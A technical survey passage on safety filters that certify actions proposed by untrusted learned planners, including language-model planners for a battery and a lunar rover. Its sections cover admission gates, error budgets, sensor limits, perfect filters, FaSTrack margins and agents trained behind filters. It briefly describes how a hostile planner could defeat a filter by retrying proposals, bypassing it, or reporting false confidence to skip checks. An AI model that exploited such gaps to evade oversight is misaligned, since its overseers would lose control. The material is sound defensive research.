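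*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) measured a similar effect in gates that control which new skills enter a registry for AI agents. A gate that ran one statistical test on a fixed number of results admitted about 5% of useless skills, while one that repeated the test as results came in admitted up to 34.5%. The error grew for the same reason, although here the checker did the retrying.

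One fix is to limit the planner to $k$ attempts. If each test has an error rate of at most $\alpha/k$, regardless of what happened before, the total error rate is at most $\alpha$. For 50 attempts and a total of 0.05, each test may pass a bad action at most one time in a thousand. Wan and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any number of attempts.

### Certifying a set of actions

In their design, the filter computes a whole set $\hat A$ of permitted actions and admits a proposal only if it lies in that set. They call an action *viable* in state $x$ if it breaks no rule and leaves the fallback controller able to take over afterwards. Let $A_{\text{viable}}(x)$ contain all such actions. The filter fails if its set contains even one action that isn't viable:

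$$B=\{\hat A\not\subseteq A_{\text{viable}}(x)\}.$$

Wan and colleagues prove that, for the worst possible planner, the probability of carrying out a non-viable proposal equals the probability of $B$. The machine only carries out proposals from $\hat A$, so it can carry out a non-viable one only if the filter has failed and $\hat A$ contains it. Conversely, a planner with access to both the true state and $\hat A$ could propose a non-viable action whenever $\hat A$ contains one. No real planner has that much information, but a guarantee for every planner has to cover this one too.

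A limit on bad admissions therefore holds for all planners if and only if the whole set meets it. Testing proposals one at a time also defines a set, which consists of all the actions that would pass. With 50 bad candidates and independent errors at $\alpha=0.05$, that set contains a bad action with probability 0.92. The 0.05 error rate is correct for each candidate, but the relevant probability for a planner that can choose among them is 0.92.

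For actual accidents, the theorem works in one direction only. If $\bar\alpha_t$ limits the probability that the set fails at decision $t$, then over $T$ decisions

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\alpha_t+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the remaining risk in the fallback and its design-time proof. Sound sets are therefore sufficient for safety, given a valid fallback, but they aren't necessary. A non-viable action merely lacks a proof of safety. If the designer of the braking car assumes a wet road, holding 30 m/s at 100 metres from the wall isn't viable, but on a dry road a faulty filter could admit this command every day without an accident.

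Like a tracking-error bound, the bound still holds when the planner is replaced, and here the replacement can even happen during a run. A bad planner only causes more refusals and more use of the fallback.

### Conditions on the rest of the system

All of the planner's commands to the actuators must pass through the filter. If the planner can bypass it 1% of the time and always uses that access to command a bad action, the machine carries out a bad action at least 1% of the time, however good the filter is. The theorem also assumes a single filter. If separate filters guard separate channels, what one can infer about the state may depend on what the others do, and the calculation must be redone.

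The safety of the set must not depend on unverified information from the planner. If the planner suggests a smaller set, the filter can safely use the overlap with its own certified set. But if the filter skips a check whenever the planner reports high confidence, a hostile planner will avoid the check by always reporting high confidence.

The fallback must work from every state the admitted actions can lead to. Engineers must show this at design time, and any doubt that it holds counts towards $\eta$.

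*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an approximate check can also break the guarantee. Suppose an action is safe if its score is at least 10, and a network estimates scores to within 0.2. An unsafe action with a true score of 9.9 may receive an estimate of 10.1 and pass. As with the learned value functions described earlier, a stricter threshold is certain to prevent this only if the network's error has a proven limit.

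Zhou and colleagues therefore use an exact checker for safety and a learned network only to judge cost. They tested this on simulated battery management. In 98% of episodes, an unmodified language model with 12 billion parameters proposed actions that would have broken the battery's limits, but with the checker and a trusted solver as the fallback, the system applied none of them. An attacker with full knowledge of the checker could at most make it refuse every proposal, in which case the system ran no faster than the solver alone but stayed within the limits.

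### Dividing the risk

The sum in the bound makes long runs demanding. If a designer allows a total risk of 0.001 over 100,000 decisions, and the fallback uses up none of it, each decision gets

$$\frac{0.001}{100{,}000}=0.00000001.$$

At ten decisions a second, a planner makes 100,000 decisions in less than three hours. Conformal prediction would need 99,999,999 recorded runs to support a failure rate of one in 100 million per decision. If the filter instead tested proposals one at a time and allowed 50 attempts per decision, each test could err at most once in five billion times to keep the same failure rate.

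Wan and colleagues avoid this division by confining the statistics to the estimate of the state. At each moment, the software keeps a set $C_t$ of states that the machine might be in. The probability that the true state falls outside this set at any time during the run must be at most $\Gamma$. The filter then admits only actions that are viable in every state in the set:

$$A_{\text{common}}(C_t)=\bigcap_{x\in C_t}A_{\text{viable}}(x).$$

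If the software computes this exactly, or errs only by leaving actions out, the admission step adds no risk:

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le\Gamma+\eta.$$

Half of the 0.001 budget can now go to the estimate and half to the fallback, and retries use none of it. The formula no longer includes the number of decisions, although a longer run will usually need a wider set of states for the same $\Gamma$.

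Measurement error increases the distance the filter must keep from the wall. With exact measurements and a check every 0.1 seconds, the car from the previous section could hold 30 m/s until it was 78 metres from the wall. Suppose its measured speed can be wrong by 1 m/s and its measured distance by 2 metres. The filter has to assume 31 m/s, which requires 83.2 metres, and add 2 metres for the distance error. It therefore can't let the car hold its speed once the measured distance drops below 85.2 metres. Better sensors would reduce the extra 7 metres without changing the guarantee.

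Two mistakes in building $C_t$ can invalidate the total. The first is to compute a 95% interval for each of 13 state variables and treat the combination as a 95% set. If the errors are independent, all 13 intervals are correct at once only $0.95^{13}\approx 51\%$ of the time. The second is to calibrate the set on one planner's runs. The set then fails for a new planner, as a margin from recorded errors does.

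### When the sensors cannot tell two situations apart

All this assumes that some filter can be both reliable and useful. Suppose a robot's planner proposes to drive through a doorway whose glass door may be open or closed, and the robot's camera can't see the glass. The camera image is the same in both cases, so the filter must admit the proposal with the same probability $q$ in both. It therefore allows a collision with probability $q$ when the door is closed and wrongly refuses with probability $1-q$ when the door is open. These probabilities always add up to 1, so a filter that lets the robot hit a closed door only 1% of the time also keeps it from using an open one 99% of the time.

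The second theorem of Wan and colleagues extends this to sensors that give some information:

$$\bar\alpha+\beta+\delta\ge 1.$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is the risk of a faulty set in the dangerous situation, and $\beta$ is the probability of refusing the action in the safe situation. The distinguishability $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the sensor data in the two situations. It is 0 if the data are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. The result holds for every admission rule, including rules that use chance or choose which measurements to take.

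Suppose the robot has a sonar that reports glass 70% of the time when the door is closed and 10% of the time when it is open. Then $\delta=0.6$, so risk and lost usefulness must add up to at least 0.4. A filter that admits the proposal unless the sonar reports glass has a risk of 0.3 and a loss of 0.1, which meets the limit exactly. If the designer demands a risk of 0.001, the formula requires a loss of at least 0.399. With this sonar, the smallest achievable loss is 0.997, because a closed door often produces the same reading as an open one. The theorem gives only a lower bound on the loss, which can be much higher when the permitted risk is low.

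More readings help if their errors are independent. A filter that requires six consecutive readings that show no glass has a risk of $0.3^6=0.0007$ and lets the robot through 53% of open doors. But if the sonar misses the glass because of the angle, all six readings may be wrong together.

A robot can still be safe without knowing which of two situations it is in. Its designers can rule out the dangerous one beforehand, for example by fixing the door open. Alternatively, the filter can admit only actions that are safe in both, such as taking another route. If no action is safe in both, the fallback stops the robot.

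In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) have a simulated rover gather more information only before actions it can't undo. Its planner is a language model. The rover may try reversible actions on an assumption, such as reaching for a spare part where the inventory lists it. Before an irreversible action, such as pulling a module out of a powered unit, the rover's sensors or the ground team must confirm every precondition. If the measurements are correct, the rover never starts an irreversible action whose preconditions are false, whatever the planner proposes. The proof relies on updating the rover's knowledge only from measurements, not from the planner's statements.

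In 21,000 simulated trials with correct measurements, the rover took no hazardous action. It took a hazardous action in 2 of 1,000 trials when 5% of its sensor readings were wrong, and in 4 of 1,000 when 10% were wrong. A more permissive rule, which allowed any action whose preconditions were not known to be false, led to a hazardous action in about 7% of trials with correct measurements.

Getting the information takes time. The rover took 5.7 seconds to read a serial plate and 308.5 seconds to ask Earth for permission. Huang and colleagues also prove that any method acting only on confirmed knowledge must spend at least a certain time before an irreversible step. In 17 of 19 such cases in their detailed simulations, the rover spent exactly this minimum.

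### What a perfect filter costs

Refusals can also hurt performance when the sensors are good. Much of the work on this concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error from a numerical reward. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, point out that a policy trained without a filter is not necessarily the best safe policy once a filter corrects its actions. For instance, a robot may learn to cut across a forbidden area and then stand at the edge because the filter stops it there. If it had trained with the filter, it could have learned to go round.

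The effect can be large. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to drive in a circle between walls. Its average return was 19.2 when it trained through a learned filter, but 9.0 when its training did not account for the filter.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that training with a sufficiently permissive filter removes this loss in the long run. Their theorem concerns a machine that must never enter a set of failure states. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest invariant set that avoids failure, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contain every action after which the next state is certain to be in $\Omega^*$. A filter $\phi$ is *perfect* if, for every state $s$ in $\Omega^*$,

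$$\phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every action } a,$$

$$\phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ for every } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

So it always outputs a safe action and never changes one that is already safe. If the policy trains and later runs behind such a filter, three things follow:

1. The machine never leaves $\Omega^*$, even during training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place.
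3. If the learned policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return possible behind the filter, it also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return of any policy that never fails.

The third point follows from the definition of a perfect filter. Its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions, so choosing the best proposal and letting the filter correct it is the same as choosing the best safe action:

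$$\sup_{a\in A}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\}=\sup_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $V$ the value of future rewards, which count for less the later they come because $\gamma<1$. The best return solves the equation that sets $V(s)$ equal to this expression. The equation has only one bounded solution, so the best return behind the filter equals the best safe return.

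The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every run starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that the machine, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. The filter also needs access to the true state. The comparison is with the best policy that never fails, and a policy that may crash occasionally could earn more reward.

A filter can still slow learning, as Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Suppose the filter requires the car to brake at 3 m/s² or more. If the policy proposes to hold its speed, or to accelerate at 3 or 6 m/s², the filter replaces the proposal with braking at 3 m/s². All three proposals then earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which is closest to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues show that this can stall learning before it reaches the best safe action.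 A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, but this changes the goal of training, so the exact equivalence no longer holds.

### Results in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a small car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated benchmark tasks. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target inside a walled square with four pillars. In the Circle task, it follows a circle as fast as possible without crossing the surrounding walls.

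The experiments compared two filters, both with a learned fallback policy. The first simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action if the car comes to a safe stop. The second uses a learned network to assess whether the car is safe. The two baselines had no filter. One ended the episode at a violation, and the other, constrained policy optimisation, tried to keep the expected number of violations within a set limit.

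The policy with the simulating filter committed no violations in either task over five random seeds. The policy with the learned judge committed some, but fewer than either baseline. Both filtered policies achieved at least as much return as the baselines. In the Circle task, the policy with the simulating filter learned faster and ended with a clearly higher return than the others, probably because it wasted less time driving into walls.

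These results agree with the theorem but test it only in part. Nobody knows the best safe return in these tasks, so the filters may keep policies from reaching it even though they match the baselines. The count of zero violations covers only the period when the car was learning its task. It excludes the fallback's earlier training, which took two million simulated steps, at least 13 times as many as the team used to compare the policies on either task. The car's world was also a simulation, which the filter could predict much better than a real road.

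### Why a permissive filter is hard to build

To satisfy both theorems, a filter must block every unsafe action and no safe ones, so it needs the exact boundary of the safe set. Oh and colleagues say that this boundary can be computed on a grid for at most about six state variables, but their car's observations had 40 variables in one task and 72 in the other. Most barrier filters that allow for disturbances protect only part of the largest safe set, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*.

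A learned boundary can be less restrictive, but a perfect filter acts only at the last moment, when even a small error can cause a failure. In the 2026 paper, a trained opponent chose the direction of pushes on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials. A learned filter that switched to the fallback at the estimated boundary raised this only to 38%, and its constant switching often kept the robot from walking forward. A learned barrier filter kept the robot safe in all 50 trials.

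But such a barrier filter isn't perfect in the sense of the 2025 theorem. The reserve that made the robot safe in these trials also makes the filter conservative, because it refuses some safe actions that would use up the reserve too quickly. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees that the best return is still achievable with the filter.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the theorem to a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. With their learned filter, the robot stayed out in 99.95% of 4,096 runs (all but about two), compared with 80% without it. The filtered robot kept 97% of the unfiltered return. They state that their filter only approximates a perfect one, so the theorem does not guarantee anything about the robot they tested.

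A weaker result still holds for an imperfect filter. If the filter leaves unchanged every action in some smaller safe set and always outputs an action from that set, the same proof shows that training behind it can reach the best return those actions allow. This loses no return if the task never needs the safe actions left out of the set, but the robot can't do the task at all if the only way to the goal is through a gap that the filter blocks.

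## Measurements of how much room the margins cost

Researchers measure conservatism in several ways, and each can be misleading. The simplest measure is the *unused margin*, the difference between the bound and the largest tracking error in a test. A large unused margin doesn't prove that the bound is too wide, since the worst permitted plan would use all of an exact HJ bound. If most of the margin stays unused, the planner mainly produced gentler plans than that.

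The number of gaps that the margins close is relatively easy to interpret. A machine can enter a gap only if the gap is wider than the machine plus a margin on each side, so a designer can count the gaps on a map that become impassable. The count depends on the map, and in an open field even a very wide margin closes no gaps. Time to the goal includes detours around closed gaps, but it also depends on the speed limit and the quality of the planner. For filters and switches, researchers often report the share of actions overridden. A low share can mean that the filter is permissive or that the controller rarely proposed dangerous actions.

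### Errors in FaSTrack's simulations

Chen and colleagues simulated a car with disturbances drawn at random from the permitted range. The tracking error stayed below 0.05 against a bound of 0.065, so about a quarter of the margin went unused. They attribute this to the fact that neither the planner nor the disturbances were adversarial.

The ten-variable drone stayed within its 0.9-metre bound in a harder test, in which the simulated wind always blew in the worst direction. But the point could move away from a hovering drone at up to 0.6 metres per second along each axis, and the wind accounted for only 0.1 of that. An ordinary random-tree planner controlled the other 0.5 and wasn't designed to maximise that speed, so the test covered only a small part of the worst case.

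The same flight shows why time to the goal is hard to interpret. The start and the goal were 24 metres apart along one axis, a distance that takes 48 seconds to cover at the top planning speed. The drone passed the last obstacle after 83.5 seconds. The margin caused some of this delay, but so did the obstacles and the planner, whose random paths made the drone appear to explore.

Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of the margin in one comparison, using the eight-variable drone. The flight took 13.4 seconds with a margin that grew over time and 14.6 seconds with a constant one, a saving of 8%. Much of the margin was still unused, since the error along the axis they plotted stayed below 0.45 metres while the smallest margin was 1.11 metres.

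All three simulations used the same equations as the computation of the bound, so they could have exposed a programming error or a grid that was too coarse, but not a difference between the model and a real machine.

### Switching to a slower planner

The drone of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues needs less room near obstacles because it switches there to a slower planning model with a smaller tracking-error bound (TEB). Switching from a slow model to a fast one is safe because, in their examples, the large TEB contains the small one. Switching from fast to slow is harder, since the drone may be anywhere in the large TEB and must get inside the small one before the slow plan begins.

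While moving into a smaller TEB, the machine may have to leave the large one. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues give the example of a car that drives at a fixed speed and has a minimum turning radius. It can stay at a certain distance from a point by circling it as tightly as it can. To get closer, it has to leave the circle and turn back towards the point, which first takes it farther away. The planner therefore needs a separate *switching safety bound* that covers the whole transition.

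HJ reachability also gives this bound. The computation starts from the small TEB and works backwards in time to find all states from which the machine can enter it, whatever the plan and the disturbance do. It stops when this set covers the large TEB. The switching bound is the set's extent in position. This bound can be larger than necessary, because the set also contains states that no machine coming from the large TEB would visit.

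In flight, the software builds a tree of waypoints and tries the fastest planner first. If a fast planner reaches a waypoint near a narrow gap and only a slow one can continue, the machine must be inside the slow planner's smaller TEB by the time it arrives at that waypoint. It therefore has to make the transition on the previous segment, which the software rechecks with the switching bound. If an obstacle is too close, the software discards the new waypoint or switches to a slower planner further back.

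The team tested the method on the six-variable drone, first in simulation and then with a Crazyflie 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor. In simulation, the drone discovered spherical obstacles as it flew, and replanning typically took well under a second. In the laboratory, motion-capture cameras measured the real drone's position about 235 times a second, and a computer sent it commands by radio 100 times a second. The drone avoided the obstacles and stayed well inside the TEB, even when the TEB changed size during a switch.

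This drone was an easy case, because each of its axes behaves like the machine on a line. For such machines the switching bound equals the larger TEB, so the transition needs no extra room. The tests therefore don't show how much room a car would need. The cameras also measured position far better than a drone's own sensors usually can. The flights support the claim that switching is safe for this drone, but they don't measure how much time it saves.

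### A margin for every speed

With a few fixed planners, the robot often has to fly slower than the available room would permit. Jeong and colleagues make the speed limit continuously adjustable in a method they call Parametric FaSTrack. They add the limit $\beta$ to the relative state as a variable that never changes during the chase:

$$\dot r=g(r,u_s,u_p,d),\qquad \dot\beta=0,\qquad u_p\in\mathcal U_p(\beta).$$

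A DeepReach network then learns $V(r;\beta)$ for the whole range of limits at once. For a car with four state variables and a separate limit for each of two directions, training took ten and a half hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

During the drive, the software measures the distance $D$ from the machine to the nearest obstacle and picks the highest speed limit whose TEB fits inside a circle of radius $D/2$. The planned point is then at most $D/2$ from the machine, so it is at least $D/2$ from the obstacle. Since the machine stays within $D/2$ of the point, it can't reach the obstacle. If no TEB fits, the software uses the lowest limit and relies on the path, which already stays at least the smallest TEB away from every obstacle.

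For the machine on a line in still air, this rule gives

$$\frac{v^2}{a}\le\frac D2\quad\Rightarrow\quad v\le\sqrt{\frac{aD}{2}}.$$

With $a=2$ m/s², the point may move at 2 m/s when the nearest obstacle is 4 metres away, 1 m/s at 1 metre and 0.5 m/s at 0.25 metres. The sensors' range must be twice the largest tracking-error bound.

Slowing down, like switching planners, can leave the machine outside the new, smaller tracking-error bound. The software then moves the planned point to a spot close enough to the machine and clear of the enlarged obstacles, and replans from there, rather than waiting for the machine. In a simulated drone flight, it never had to move the point.

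Jeong and colleagues compared four planners on the same obstacle maps, with 20 simulated runs each. One of them, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), samples many possible trajectories and gives no safety guarantee.

| Planner | Average time to goal | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original FaSTrack | 37.31 s | 0% |
| Switching between planners | 30.11 s | 0% |
| Parametric FaSTrack | 22.47 s | 0% |
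| MPPI | 10.94 s | 35% |

The paper reports navigation up to 40% faster. This figure matches the reduction in travel time from the original FaSTrack, which had to plan a detour around the obstacles. The reduction compared with switching is 25%. MPPI was twice as fast as Parametric FaSTrack, but comparing the two is a poor way to measure how much the margin slows navigation, because MPPI saved time partly by taking paths that led to collisions.

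Twenty runs without a collision can't rule out a collision rate as high as 14%. The case for safety therefore depends on the learned tracking-error bound, and Jeong and colleagues left formal guarantees for that bound to future work.

### Using knowledge of the planner

Switching and Parametric FaSTrack still allow the planned point to change direction at any moment. *PA-FaSTrack* (Sahraeekhanghah and Chen, 2021) drops this assumption. It is "planner-aware" ("PA"), meaning that it builds knowledge of the planner into the computation, such as the fact that random-tree planners commonly produce paths made of straight segments. Sahraeekhanghah's 2022 thesis, also titled *PA-FaSTrack*, works out the method for a point that moves along each segment at a constant speed.

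Seen from the moving point, the planner has no choice left on a straight segment. The planner's input disappears from the min-max term of the HJ inequality, and only the disturbance still acts as an opponent:

$$H=\min_{u_s}\max_{d}\;\hat g(r,u_s,d)\cdot\nabla \tilde V.$$

Here $\hat g$ describes the relative motion in a frame that points along the segment.

The planner's choices return at the corners. When the path turns, the machine stays where it is, but its position relative to the direction of travel rotates. A car that was one metre behind the point before a right-angled turn is one metre to its side afterwards. The software therefore takes all relative states possible at the end of segment $i$, rotates them into the new frame to get a set $c_{i+1}$, and finds the largest value in that set:

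$$\rho_{i+1}=\max_{r\in c_{i+1}}V(r).$$

This is the bound for the next segment. The software assumes the worst case at every corner, so the bounds grow along the path. When it replans, it starts a new sequence of bounds from the machine's actual error.

In a simulation of a five-variable car following a point at 1 m/s, the smallest bound fell from 4.8 to 1.2 metres. The car drove through a passage between initially unknown obstacles that the original margin would have closed, and its actual error came very close to the new bound. The size of the reduction is somewhat uncertain, because the thesis gives both bounds in metres but defines the car's error as a squared distance. If 4.8 and 1.2 are squared distances, the actual distances are about 2.2 and 1.1 metres, and the margin fell by half instead of three quarters.

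The narrower margin holds only for planners that propose straight segments at the assumed speed. A neural network that proposed curves or varied its speed would void the guarantee, although the original TEB would still cover it up to the speed limit. Ordinary software could convert any waypoints from a network into such segments, and the bounds would then hold. Developers who wanted smooth curves or a different speed would need to compute new bounds.

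Planning close to the actual error also requires a more accurate tracking model, because it leaves less unused margin to protect against the model's errors. Nobody has calculated how much protection the unused margin gives.

### Safe regions built during the drive

Jäger and colleagues tested a tight safe region on a real machine, the delivery robot that has to stay within one metre of its path. Their switch uses a region computed for the curvature of the path just ahead. This region always contains the single global one, because a state in the global region must allow recovery at every curvature. The computation before the drive took about 100 minutes for each of the 24 fallback settings the team tried.

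The inclusion guarantees that the region is at least as large, but doesn't establish how much larger it is. Their simulations measured a related gain, from having two fallbacks instead of one. In 1,000 runs for each set-up, a fault reversed the controller's steering for three seconds. With the slower fallback alone, the robot was on average 0.406 metres from the path when the switch took over. With both fallbacks, the average was 0.439 metres, so the unverified controller could stray 8% further. The largest deviation in any set-up was 0.98 metres, just within the one-metre limit.

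A look-ahead of one control step (0.05 seconds) was enough in these simulations, but they use the same equations as the proof, which leave out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. The team repeated the fault tests on circular paths in a more realistic simulator and on the real robot, with longer look-aheads. The table gives the largest deviations from the path, in metres.

| Look-ahead | Realistic simulator, one fallback | Real robot, one fallback | Real robot, two fallbacks |
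|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 | 11.44 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The real robot was supposed to stay within one metre of its path, but it strayed more than 11 metres with the look-ahead that had been sufficient in the matched simulation. A look-ahead of half a second kept it within the limit with either fallback alone. With both fallbacks, the combination that had given the controller the most room in simulation, the robot still broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. Only a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds kept it within the limit in every configuration.

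The longer look-ahead acts as a safety margin, and the team had to find its length by experiment. A few dozen interventions can show that a look-ahead is clearly too short, but not that 0.75 seconds is always enough. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding slip, motor delay and acceleration limits to the offline computation, so that the margin comes from a proof instead.

The robot estimates the curvature by fitting a circle to nearby waypoints. A fit to many waypoints can miss a sharp bend, while a fit to few reacts to noise and triggers unnecessary switches. The team used 5 waypoints on each side in the ideal simulation but 30 on the real robot because of noise, which made the real robot slower to detect bends.

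They also drove an urban test track with a controller trained to imitate a human driver, using a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, excluding the start and end of the track, the switch intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. The low number of interventions doesn't measure how permissive the switch is, because the controller may have driven well.

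### Updating the safe set when conditions change

A margin computed beforehand has to cover every condition the machine may meet, which wastes room if most days are calm. Assuming calm conditions instead can cause a crash, as happened to the drone that hit the floor when its operators switched on a fan. Several methods from 2026 try to avoid both problems by adjusting the safe set during operation.

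*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) describes a network that takes the current conditions as an input, much as Parametric FaSTrack takes the speed limit. When a driver or controller proposes a command, the filter compares 129 candidates, including the proposal itself and a learned recovery command. It applies the candidate closest to the proposal that doesn't use up the safety reserve too quickly. The filter uses the wrong safe set if the software supplies incorrect conditions.

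Another option is to solve the HJ equation again on the machine. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that is fast enough to make this practical for small models. A car could then update its safety boundary as road friction changes instead of relying on a friction value fixed in advance. The most direct test would compare this approach with precomputed and learned safe sets on a robot whose disturbances change during a mission, but the paper leaves that to future work. A middle course is to improve an approximate value function during operation as the machine or its surroundings change, as *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) does.

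Sensing errors can change during a mission too. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) adds the uncertainty of the state estimate to the HJ computation and treats unexpected measurements as a bounded adversarial disturbance. The unsafe set then grows and shrinks with the uncertainty in the robot's estimated position, but the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

Even a quickly recomputed bound can come too late. Suppose the machine on a line has $a=2$ m/s² and follows a point that moves at up to 1 m/s. The software estimates from recent data that disturbances reduce the machine's acceleration by at most 0.2 m/s², so it computes a margin of $1/1.8=0.56$ metres and lets the point approach a wall to exactly that distance. If a stronger wind then reduces the acceleration by 1 m/s², the margin should be 1 metre, and the point is already 0.44 metres too close.

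Slowing the point to 0.75 m/s would bring the computed margin back to about 0.56 metres. But the machine may still be moving too fast to be inside the new invariant set, so it could overshoot. A change in the disturbance bound therefore needs its own transition bound, just as a switch to a slower planner does. Without one, the planner must keep enough room for the worst conditions that could arise before the next update takes effect.

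## Experiments with learned planners in robots and aircraft

Most planners tested so far were conventional, like the random-tree planner in FaSTrack's simulated drone flight. A learned planner raises a new problem because it may train with the filter in place and adapt to it. It can then learn to use the filter as part of how it steers.

### Agents that train behind a filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) did an early study of this, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, using small networks and three simple simulations. They trained 880 agents by reinforcement learning, some without a filter and others with one of four kinds, then tested the trained agents with the filter on and off. In one simulation, the agent had to balance a pendulum. In the other two, one in two dimensions and one in three, it had to steer a spacecraft to within 20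 metres of another and arrive at less than 0.2 m/s. The docking filter enforced a speed limit that decreased as the spacecraft got closer, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres.

The table gives the share of successful runs for agents that trained behind a Simplex switch. The switch simulated its fallback to decide when to intervene, and some agents lost reward whenever it intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
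|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, many agents had come to depend on the filter. Agents trained without a penalty scored 2 on average with the filter on and −22 with it off. Each time step above the speed limit lowered the score by at least 0.1 points, so these agents must have broken the limit often when the filter was off. Whether an agent became dependent varied with the random seed, and the penalty made dependence less likely.

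An agent's dependence on the filter does no harm while the filter works, and Oh and colleagues' theorem allows for it. But if the filter fails, a dependent agent provides no second layer of protection.

The kind of filter also mattered, and agents learned best with a Simplex switch that used a precomputed safe set. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the switch intervening only at the last moment, which lets the agent experience more varied situations, whereas barrier filters correct it earlier. Agents that trained with no filter and lost reward for each violation did at least as well overall, but training this way requires a simulator in which crashes do no harm.

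The same team also used the original code to rerun earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning. Some of those studies had given the unfiltered agents harder starting positions or less careful tuning. Once the team corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

*Reachability-based trajectory design*, described earlier, can also protect an agent during training. In *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020), the agent, instead of the optimiser, chooses the parameter of each short manoeuvre. The software compares the manoeuvre's precomputed reachable set with the obstacles and adjusts the choice if it is unsafe. The agent can thus learn from long-term reward without having to crash. The tests used three simulated robots, including a drone with 12 state variables, among static obstacles. The bound on the tracking error came from samples, so the safety argument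 depends on how well they cover the possible errors.

### An agent that decides when to act

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained agents to choose both a command and how long to hold it. Longer intervals save communication, but the machine runs without correction in the meantime. Before each interval $\tau$, a filter predicts a critical quantity $q$, such as the tilt angle:

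$$\hat q=q+\tau\dot q+\tfrac12\tau^2\ddot q.$$

If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the filter switches to a standard linear controller and the shortest interval. The classical alternative always uses the linear controller and picks the longest interval for which a formula predicts that the machine will settle fast enough. The table shows the average interval in seconds.

| Machine | Classical rule | Learned, with filter | Learned, without filter |
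|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.202 | 0.385 | 0.266 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.212 | 0.308 | 0.167 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 0.080 | 0.281 | 0.222 |

The filter helped the agents learn to use longer intervals. Agents with an adjustable penalty in place of the filter chose intervals 21% to 52% shorter and had a violation rate of up to 35% on the drone. A linear controller that acted at a fixed interval close to the learned average lost control of all three machines within a few seconds. The learned agents avoided this by acting often when the machine was close to instability and rarely when it was steady. But they controlled the machines less precisely than the classical rule did, and the drone's accumulated position error was about 16 times as large.

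The proof behind the filter guarantees less than the test results suggest. It shows that, in a linearised model and at the shortest interval, the linear controller never increases an energy-like function of the state. It doesn't show that the tilt angle stays below its limit, because one state variable can grow while the function falls.

For a fourth machine, a drone with 12 state variables, even this proof fails. At the shortest interval of 0.04 seconds, the fallback controller is unstable, and errors in the linearised model can grow by 19% per step. The researchers kept this setting on purpose. The learned agent held its commands for 0.302 seconds on average and never triggered the filter, even when the researchers changed the drone's mass by 30%. An agent trained with the penalty instead of the filter also had no violations. The agents therefore avoided violations through their own behaviour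 under the tested conditions, and nothing guaranteed that the drone would recover from a mistake.

### A learned switch

In experiments by Miller and colleagues, the learned component was the envelope itself. At each step, a network selected which of two hand-written controllers, an untrusted one or a safety one, steered a vehicle following a leader.

The network earned a reward of 1 for each step on which it used the untrusted controller, and a large penalty for a violation. To make safety take priority over any amount of reward, the researchers set the penalty to

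$$p=-\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}.$$

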